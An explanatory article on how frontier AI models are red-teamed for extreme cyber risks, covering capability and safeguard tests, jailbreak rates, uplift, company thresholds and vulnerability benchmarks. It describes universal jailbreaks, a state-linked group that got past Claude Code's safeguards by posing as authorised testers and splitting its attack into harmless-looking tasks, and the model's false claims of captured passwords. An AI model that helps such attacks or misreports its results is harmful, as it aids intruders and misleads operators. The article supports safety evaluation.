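# How frontier AI models are red-teamed for extreme cyber risks, and how the findings shape safeguards and policy

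## What cyber red-teaming of an AI model tries to find out

In cyber red-teaming of an AI model, people try, under controlled conditions, to make the model attack computer systems or help somebody else attack them. The term comes from military exercises, where a "red team" plays the enemy, and security companies have long used it for people hired to probe a client's defences. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, run these tests before and after releasing a model, as do government institutes in Britain and the United States. They are mainly concerned with large-scale harm, either from an attack that stops a hospital or a power plant or from many smaller attacks at once by people who previously lacked the skill. The findings influence whether a company releases a model, which requests it blocks and whom it warns before release.

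### A break-in, step by step

A hypothetical furniture maker with two hundred employees has a website where customers can upload photographs of damaged goods. A third-party program handles the uploads, and it has a bug that lets anyone run commands of their choice on the web server by uploading a file malformed in a particular way.

That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or configuration (such as an unchanged factory password) that an attacker could use. A working version of the malformed file is an exploit. Finding the flaw and building the exploit are separate skills, and a person or a model may be good at one and poor at the other. The flaw is a zero-day while the program's maintainers don't know about it, because they have had no days to fix it. Once they learn of it and publish a fix, it becomes an N-day, which is still dangerous for everyone who hasn't installed the fix.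 The furniture maker updates its server only twice a year, so it may stay exposed to an N-day for months.

An attacker who takes over a company's web server usually wants something beyond it, such as the payroll files. The intrusion typically starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker learns what programs the company exposes to the internet. An exploit then gives initial access, here through the limited account that runs the website. From there the attacker looks for a way to gain administrator rights (privilege escalation), then moves to other machines, often with passwords found along the way (lateral movement), until they reach the payroll files and copy them or encrypt them for ransom. Throughout, the attacker has to avoid notice and keep a way back in. Real intrusions double back and skip steps, but the sequence matters for testing because failure at any step can end the attack.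 A model that writes excellent exploits but gets lost on the second machine poses a different problem from one that slowly completes the whole sequence.

### With the safeguards off, and with them on

A red team has two questions to answer about a model, and they need different tests.

In a capability test, evaluators switch off the model's cyber safeguards and measure what it can do. If the safeguards stayed on and the model refused to write an exploit, evaluators could not tell whether it was unable to write one or had only learned to refuse. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of this type, run on two recent OpenAI models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. AISI warns that, because safeguards were disabled, its results do not reflect how the models perform in public deployment.

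In a safeguard test, the model's safeguards stay on and the testers play a determined user who wants harmful help. They look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, not just one request.

Red-teamers need to test both what a model can do in a cyberattack and how often it refuses to help with one, because neither result can be inferred from the other. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, illustrate this. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for developers, ran both through its own cyber tasks. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85%. The two were about level on evading detection, at 52% and 51%. Irregular concluded that offensive use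 of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though not to fully hardened targets. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, up from 59% for Sol. Astra was therefore more capable of attacks but also more likely to refuse, so neither company's figures alone show whether the public product is more dangerous than the last one.

OpenAI measured the refusal rate itself, on its own prompts, and the model did not refuse 8.5% of them. Similar prompts tend to fail together, so attempts are not independent, but if they were, a user who made twenty would get at least one through about 83% of the time. OpenAI also monitors accounts and makes the model more conservative for users it rates as high-risk. Still, an attacker needs only one success, so an average over a fixed list of prompts is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can get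 from the model.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing up to October 2025, found that general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation across models in how well they withstood attacks (R² = 0.097). The capability measure was a science quiz, and the attacks came from a public competition covering several types of misuse, so the result may not hold for cyber misuse specifically. AISI's explanation is still plausible: the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much work its developer puts into them.

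The same institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. This is the best reason to run capability tests on a model that nobody intends to sell unprotected, because they show what an attacker could do once the safeguards fail. Safeguard tests measure how hard the safeguards are to break, which varies greatly. For biological misuse, the most heavily defended subject, AISI's experts needed ten minutes to break one system's safeguards and more than seven hours to break those of another released six months later.

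Even together, the two results do not forecast real attacks. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur, AISI) notes that an attacker would also have to use the model to get into a network, and then avoid or outpace any security team watching it.

### How hard the testers tried

A capability score depends on both the model and the set-up used to test it. A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, use tools and work over many steps. Evaluators also choose the instructions, the time limit and the computing budget, which they count in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Elicitation is the effort they put into this set-up to draw out the model's full ability.

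To measure how much elicitation matters, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model. Using a set of development tasks, they revised the command-line tool, the standing instructions and the way the agent handled long jobs. Success on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points with the same underlying model. With the improved scaffold, the model also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens needed with an unoptimised one. An attacker who does the same engineering gets the same improvements in success rate and token use.

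Failure is much weaker evidence about a model's abilities than success, because a model may fail only because the evaluators gave it a clumsy tool or stopped too early. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI accordingly described its latest network results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right about what the models can do inside the simulation, but it doesn't extend to their chances against a real company. The simulated network had no human defenders, so success there could just as well overstate those chances.

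### Help for whom

Uplift is how much further a model takes an attacker than the tools already available. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* defines it more loosely, as the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. A beginner who learns a great deal from a model gets uplift under the looser definition, but not under the stricter one if he could have got just as far in an afternoon with a search engine.

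The clean way to measure uplift is to compare a group that has the model with a group that has the same resources without it. AISI did this in biology. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. Comparable evidence is scarcer for cyber, where most headline results come from models working alone. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI's newest network test did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

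Cyber also differs from biology in who asks for help. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) gives the example of a port scanner, a program that finds where a network accepts connections. Security teams use it to find and close openings, but attackers can use it to find a way in. Most knowledge about attacks is similarly dual-use, and the people who ask AI services for it are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. The paper was written for Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, but the point doesn't depend on that commercial interest. A model that refuses every question about attacks fails to help the people who protect networks, and a proper safeguard test counts those refusals as errors.

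They also argue that an attacker who is refused can use another model. In September 2026 Scale put 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to six models, and another model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The most permissive, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and alter), gave such answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model did so for under 16%, and the two lowest for under 1%. That removes the case for refusing a question about port scanners. The argument is weaker for the hardest work, because open models trail the closed frontier by four to eight months, according to AISI's trends report, which drew on outside data. Refusing work that only the most capable models can do does withhold something for a while. Developers therefore try to sort requests instead of banning the subject, using automatic filters and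 special access for vetted defenders.

### Who does the testing

A developer's own staff have the most access to a model. They can test unfinished versions, remove safeguards at will and rerun an experiment the next morning. Anthropic calls its group the Frontier Red Team. Newton Cheng, who led its cyber testing, started a thousand copies of a model with one click, each instructed to break into a different simulated target, according to Postimees' *AI-teadlased arvutitest apokalüptilisi stsenaariume välja võlumas*, an Estonian translation of a Wall Street Journal report from about two years after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI combines internal and external jailbreak testing and rechecks each new model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. The weakness of internal testing is that the testers work for the company that wants to sell the model.

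Government institutes are separate from the company but depend on it for access. AISI, founded in 2023, often receives models before launch, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to demand them and relies on developers' goodwill. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works by agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which few private testers could offer.

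The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has since weakened. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

Private firms such as Irregular and XBOW bring their own specialists and tools. XBOW, which sells offensive security testing, had ten experts test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that XBOW found the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. Contracts determine what such firms can see, and Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or do without outside evaluators. Researchers with no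 agreement have the same access as ordinary customers. They can test a closed model's safeguards, but to test capabilities without safeguards they must use open-weight models.

### From chat questions to real software

In much of the cyber testing done in 2023, a specialist asked the model in a chat window to explain a flaw or write code, and then judged the answer. This measured the model's knowledge but gave little evidence of whether it could act on that knowledge.

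In capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from hacking competitions, the evaluator hides a short string of text behind a flaw in a small system, and the model has to exploit the flaw to recover it. A computer can mark thousands of attempts because it only has to check whether the model produced the string. AISI grades these tasks by how much experience a human would need to complete them. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models completed apprentice-level tasks, meant for someone with less than a year in the field, 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% two years later. (The full report gives the earlier figure as "under 9%".) In 2025, a model completed for the first time an expert-level task, one that calls for at least ten years' experience.

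Those numbers are already out of date. In spring 2026 Mythos Preview completed about 85% of the apprentice tasks and, with a budget of 50 million tokens, 73% of the expert ones, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A test is no longer useful for comparing the best models once they nearly always pass it. Capture-the-flag tasks, however difficult, also test only one skill or a few each, while the intruder at the furniture maker had to combine many.

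To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, evaluators built simulated networks called cyber ranges. In AISI's 2025 results from one range, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the other two. A year later, models were completing entire ranges, including one with no deliberately built attack path.

The last step was to test models on real software. In April 2026, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, some of them decades old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Nobody planted those flaws, so testers have no hidden string to check against, and a person has to confirm that each flaw exists and matters. Because the flaws are in programs people are running, testers need to tell the maintainers about each confirmed flaw before an attacker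 finds it too.

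## Deciding which attacks matter and where to set the threshold

Nobody can test a model on every possible attack, so a red team has to decide which attacks would do extreme harm and which part of each one a model might make easier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the company's dangerous-capability levels, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Evaluators can't test for that outcome directly, so the team names an attacker, a target and the steps between them, and then works out which step now takes the attacker the most skill or time.

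### From a feared outcome to a test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three catastrophic scenarios: an attacker builds an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disrupts industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, or breaks into the international financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. These scenarios are somewhat broader than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, since a loss of a few billion dollars would fall well short of it. For each scenario, OpenAI assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort that an attacker needs, and it considers small groups as well as rich ones.

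The choice of attacker changes what the test should measure. A state hacking unit already employs people who write exploits, so a model mostly saves it time, whereas a novice may be unable to write one without help. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also distinguish between a person who uses a model as a collaborator and a model that runs the attack itself. They test the first case with capture-the-flag tasks and the second with longer attacks in realistic environments. The capture-the-flag tasks are a rough stand-in for collaboration because no human takes part. They measure skills the model could contribute, which may differ from what a person would achieve with its help.

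The hypothetical furniture maker from the previous section can illustrate why the time-consuming step matters. Suppose an experienced attacker needs 80 hours (an invented figure) for the whole job, and a model saves 90% of the work on one stage.

| Stage | Without a model | Model helps find the flawed program | Model helps build the exploit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Find the flawed upload program | 10 | 1 | 10 |
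| Build a working exploit | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Get into the web server | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reach the payroll files | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Copy and encrypt them | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total hours** | **80** | **71** | **44** |

The same 90% saving takes 9 hours off the job in one case and 36 in the other. If a stage takes a share *s* of the total time and the model saves a fraction *r* of that stage, the total falls by a fraction *r × s*. An attacker with 880 hours could carry out 11 such attacks without the model, 12 with help on the first stage and 20 with help on the second.

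Once the exploit takes only 4 hours, moving through the network becomes the longest step, at 20 hours or 45% of the total. Cutting that by 90% too would bring the job down to 26 hours. A team that keeps testing exploit-writing because it used to be the hard part would miss this, so teams have to redo the analysis as models improve.

Hours saved don't fully measure how much a model helps a novice, though. If he could never have built the exploit, there is no 40-hour figure to reduce, and a model that builds it for him makes the attack possible. A threat model for novices therefore needs to record which stages stop them altogether.

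### Google DeepMind's bottleneck method

At Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) turned this reasoning into a method in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They compare it to measuring inflation, in which statisticians track the price of a basket of goods. The researchers wanted to track the cost of a basket of typical attacks as models improve.

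To choose the attacks, the researchers examined over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued, along with records of other incidents. They looked for attacks that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. This left seven types: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, zero-day attacks and two ways of inserting malicious code into websites.

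They then split each attack into the seven phases of the "Cyberattack Chain", a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The phases, in order, are reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious code), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (a hidden channel to the compromised machine), and "actions on objectives" (such as stealing the files).

To find the expensive phases, the researchers used a survey and breach records from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In the survey, ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen high-impact attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. For each phase, they gave a range of human-days and direct expenses, assuming that a Google security expert of median skill did the work without AI. Two experts estimated each of seven attacks, while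 one expert estimated each of the other six and a second commented on the result. The researchers converted labour into money at a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

Weaponization took 36% of resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases. Reconnaissance took 19% and was a bottleneck in seven. Exploitation averaged just under 10%, and installation about 3%. Some of the figures are sensitive to individual cases. For example, including SolarWinds raises the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000. The experts also estimated costs as if a well-paid colleague were doing the work, and a criminal gang that buys its exploits would have a different bottleneck.

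The researchers matched 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, to the bottlenecks. They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on them, allowing it 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50, including 4 of 28 medium challenges and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often mistyped commands or got stuck trying small variations on an idea that hadn't worked. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers a breakthrough.

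That model, now long out of date, succeeded on 40% of challenges about avoiding detection but only about 6% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers argued that evaluators were concentrating on exploitation and neglecting evasion, where models already showed promise. In Irregular's tests, Astra did better on exploitation than on evasion. The challenges may not be the same, so the results can't be compared directly, but the stage where a model helps least seems to have changed.

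Rodriguez and colleagues proposed a "cost differential score" based on how much time and expertise a model saves, but the results they report are solve rates. This is a large gap in the method, because we can't tell from a 6% solve rate how many of the 40 hours in the furniture-maker example a model would save. Somebody would have to time attackers with and without the model to find out.

### What real misuse adds

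Records of actual misuse help ground a threat model in what attackers do, rather than only in what worries security experts. Much of the misuse that Rodriguez and colleagues catalogued was mundane. Attackers used AI models to research published vulnerabilities and target organisations' staff and to make fraudulent business emails more persuasive. They also asked for administrative commands to use after a break-in. These uses fit the researchers' view that models at the time mainly added speed and scale.

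In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state, which it called GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people making only a handful of decisions per target. The attackers had posed as a security firm doing authorised tests and had split the operation into harmless-looking tasks. The model's output also included false claims, such as having obtained passwords that did not work.

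Outside security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that would have let other defenders check it. The attackers also relied largely on ordinary open-source tools, so critics questioned how much was new. Even if accurate, the 80 to 90% figure is hard to use because it measures the model's share of the work, not the time the attackers saved. If the model did 90% of the steps but people then had to check passwords it had made up, the attackers may have saved much less than 90% of their time.

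Even on a sceptical reading, the case belongs in a threat model. It suggests testing a scenario in which a skilled group uses a model to run common tools against many targets at once, rather than the earlier scenario of a beginner asking for malware. The human time needed to check the model's claims also seems to be a bottleneck, which the Cyberattack Chain leaves out.

### Writing the threshold down

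A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for cyber. A model reaches one of them, High, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". This focus on bottlenecks is similar to the cost analysis above.

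There are also two ways to reach Critical. The first is for a model with tools to "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" and to do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is for it to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when "given only a high level desired goal".

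In practice, High and Critical differ in when the duties begin. A High model needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if nobody plans to release it, because it could do damage from inside the company. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, its rule is to "halt further development".

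Neither definition contains a number. In a later post about cyber resilience, OpenAI described High as the ability to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or to meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The first of these abilities sounds much like Critical. The two levels then differ mostly in how many systems the model can break, how serious the flaws are and whether a person has to help.

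The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set the cyber threshold at the point where a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Because this threshold depends on consequences, evaluators need both a test score and an estimate of how many attackers would use the model and what they would achieve.

Anthropic, by contrast, listed cyber operations as a subject for investigation in its 2025 policy but set no formal threshold for them. The March 2025 revisions to its thresholds concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February of that year, relies heavily on regular Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review.

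Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its cyber abilities, but this was most likely a judgement outside the policy's formal requirements. In the model's system card, Anthropic cited a duty to publish a discussion of how a new model changes its risk analysis when it releases one "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company failed to do this when the policy required it. Whether or not that is right, a duty to publish a discussion cannot oblige a company to hold a model back. Withholding the model may well have been a good decision, but outsiders could not have predicted it from a written threshold, and they have little basis for predicting the next one.

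### The evidence for calling Astra Critical

OpenAI's decision about Astra is the most detailed public example of a company applying a cyber threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), a statement dated 7 August, reported that the company had concluded the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting to resolve this uncertainty. On 1 September it announced that it believed Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

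Part of the evidence came from automated tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working exploits. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated, because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it recalled. So OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days during the test.

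The expert-led tests bear more directly on the definition. OpenAI's staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a chain of exploits that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to find new flaws in the kernel and use them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

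These expert tests are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days in hardened software without human guidance. They are weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems and at "all severity levels", because they covered only one browser and one kernel. Irregular's tests broaden the evidence somewhat. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34, and Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

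Irregular's result and OpenAI's designation can both be right, because neither the threshold nor the published evidence defines "hardened". Astra qualifies if the term covers a well-maintained commercial browser, but the published evidence doesn't show that it qualifies if the term means the best-defended systems anyone runs. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which seems sensible for a model that had improved so much in one generation. It later gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

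### Can a developer judge itself?

OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion but is not required to. The finding depends partly on test scores, but OpenAI also allows for "holistic judgment".

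A company might rate its model just below a threshold to avoid delaying a launch. Astra is some evidence against this, because OpenAI rated the model above the threshold and accepted delays when a more self-serving company could have called the evidence incomplete. However, a Critical rating also advertises how capable a model is, which gives companies some incentive to assign one. This one case also can't show how a company handles close calls that it never publishes.

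The objection is stronger for what happens after a model reaches the threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the company had said it could not rule out that level, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later OpenAI designated Astra under the old wording. It had paused some of Astra's development and continued the rest under stricter controls. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this satisfied the rule about halting, because the 2025 framework left the Critical standard to be specified later.

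OpenAI also judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and began releasing the model two days after the designation. The published test for sufficiency is loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High standard "super vague" and says nobody can tell what level of assurance would satisfy it. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, find that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but it would decide for itself whether it had met them.

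Such thresholds are still useful. Because OpenAI had published its wording in advance, outsiders could compare the Astra evidence with it phrase by phrase and see where the evidence was thin. They have much less to work with for Mythos Preview. Outsiders still cannot see the unpublished results and have no say in the decision. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI proposes that governments strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before deployment and support independent assessments.

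## Testing whether a model can find and exploit software flaws

OpenAI's High and Critical levels both refer to finding flaws in software and building exploits for them. Testers long measured these skills with puzzles, but the puzzles are now too easy for the best models. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, solved all of Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks.

Even scores just short of the maximum can hide large differences in ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined whether people had overhyped Mythos Preview. It noted that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them. The two models looked similar on those tests, even though Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

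Tests built from old flaws in real software are harder, but a model may have read the answers in training. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's red team asked the model to exploit a set of known flaws in Linux. In a few cases, the model referred to walkthroughs that had already been published. A remembered exploit is as useful to an attacker as an invented one, but testers want to know how the model will do on flaws that nobody has written about yet.

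A zero-day avoids this problem because an unpublished flaw can't be in the training data. The model may have learned from similar flaws, but so do human researchers. But nobody knows how many flaws remain in an operating system, so testers can't calculate what share the model missed. They also can't fairly repeat the search with next year's model, because maintainers will have fixed and described many of the flaws by then. Testers therefore still need benchmarks of known flaws to compare models.

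### Anthropic's search for zero-days

Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview with a simple set-up in spring 2026. They put a program and its source code in a container, a computing environment cut off from the internet and other systems. They started the model inside Claude Code with a paragraph of instructions that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model typically read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to check them. It could add debugging code and try again as many times as needed. It finished by either reporting that it had found no flaw or writing up the one it had found, with an input that demonstrated the flaw and steps for reproducing it.

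A thousand copies of the model with the same instructions would tend to find the same flaw, so the team gave each copy a different file to concentrate on. The model first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain something interesting. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that handles logins or interprets raw data from the internet might get a 5. The team started with the files rated 5 and worked down.

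Another copy of the model then checked whether the flaw in each report was "real and interesting". This removed correct but trivial reports, such as those about flaws that affect almost nobody. Anthropic sent the remaining reports of the most severe flaws to professional security reviewers, who checked them before anyone contacted the software's maintainers.

Almost all of the flaws came from runs with no human intervention after the first prompt. People still chose the projects and built the set-up, but neither required much security knowledge specific to the program being tested. Carlini and colleagues also say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for exploits overnight and found a complete, working one in the morning. This is an anecdote, and they don't say how many nights produced nothing, but it is relevant to how much models help novices, which the benchmarks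 mostly don't measure.

### Telling real flaws from false reports

Language models can write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. Partly for this reason, the team concentrated on memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't access. A tool called AddressSanitizer can detect these flaws automatically.

Suppose the furniture maker's upload program sets aside 1,000 bytes for a photograph's name, and a malformed file makes it write 1,001. The program may carry on normally if the extra byte lands on something unimportant. AddressSanitizer adds checks to the program when a developer builds it. It marks as forbidden the memory around each block and any memory the program has already released, and it stops the program as soon as it touches a forbidden area. A tester can then run the program on the model's file. If AddressSanitizer stops it, the program has made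 an illegal memory access, whether or not the model explained the flaw well.

This worked very well in an earlier test, where all 112 of Opus 4.6's reports of flaws in the Firefox browser were real. But the detector only reacts to what the program does with a particular input, so it can't confirm a flaw that the model correctly spots but can't produce an input to trigger.

Checking for illegal memory accesses also can't detect logic flaws, in which a program does something its designers didn't intend. A login page that lets somebody in without a password, for example, may make only legal memory accesses. Mythos Preview reported many logic flaws, including complete bypasses of login systems, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't validate these with the same near-certainty as memory errors. Claims about logic flaws therefore depend much more on human reviewers.

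The reviewers also rated the severity of the flaws. In 198 reports that they checked by hand, their rating matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and was within one level of it 98% of the time. From this, Anthropic estimated that its unreviewed reports contained over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

The estimate holds only if the 198 reports are typical of the rest. Anthropic sent reviewers the most severe reports first, so the agreement rate is weak evidence of how well the model rates minor flaws. The reviewers were also Anthropic's contractors, and if they could see the model's rating before choosing their own, that would have raised the agreement rate. Even so, a model that regularly mistook trivial flaws for critical ones would have been unlikely to reach 89% agreement.

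### From a flaw to an exploit

A confirmed flaw may be of little use to an attacker. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old memory flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. The detector confirmed the flaw, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. In Linux, the model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the system's layers of defence kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. It did build several exploits that give full control of a Linux machine to someone who already has an ordinary account on it.

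The team tested exploit-building separately on the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, which runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, so the models only had to exploit them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts, Mythos Preview gained register control, meaning it could set values in the processor's small internal data stores, but it didn't produce a full exploit.

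The increase from 2 to 181 is too large to be due to chance. But the 181 are successful attempts, not 181 different flaws, and the exact success rate can't be calculated because the number of attempts is given only as "several hundred". The test program also lacked some of Firefox's defences, including the process sandbox, which makes it hard for code from a web page to reach the rest of the computer. An exploit that worked in this test would therefore have needed further work to take over a Firefox user's machine. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview has also broken out of browser sandboxes with all defences on, but they withheld the details because the flaws were still unpatched.

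A different Anthropic test, the crash ladder, covers both finding and exploiting flaws. The company regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests such software. Each model gets one run at each of the projects' roughly 7,000 entry points, where a program takes in data from outside. Testers grade the worst crash the model caused on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to full control over which instructions the program executes next (tier 5).

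Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 combined, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten complete takeovers at tier 5, where the other two models had none. Counting only crashes would have shown that the total at the two lowest tiers slightly more than doubled, but not the more dangerous increase in takeovers.

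Ten takeovers in 7,000 runs is a rate of one in 700. That would be too low to be useful to a human researcher working through the entry points one at a time, but it matters much more for a model that can make 7,000 attempts in parallel. Each takeover was in a different program with the latest fixes installed, so the model had to find the flaws itself.

### Three benchmarks for different stages

Three public benchmarks allow a more systematic comparison of models, and each tests a different point between finding a flaw and exploiting it. *CyberGym* (2025) focuses least on exploitation. It contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 projects. In the main test, the model receives a description of a flaw and the source code from before the fix, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The description makes the flaw easier to find, and the model can pass without exploiting it.

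The same researchers also let two models search 431 projects without descriptions of the flaws. According to CyberGym's website, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, triggered 56 crashes, which yielded 22 confirmed zero-days. Counting every crash as a new flaw would have overstated the result by a factor of about two and a half.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks drawn from ordinary programs, Google's V8 engine and the Linux kernel. Each task starts where CyberGym's main test ends, with an input that already triggers the flaw. The model has to build an exploit that runs code with privileges it shouldn't have, and prove it by retrieving a secret string it could not otherwise reach. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and helped run some of the experiments.

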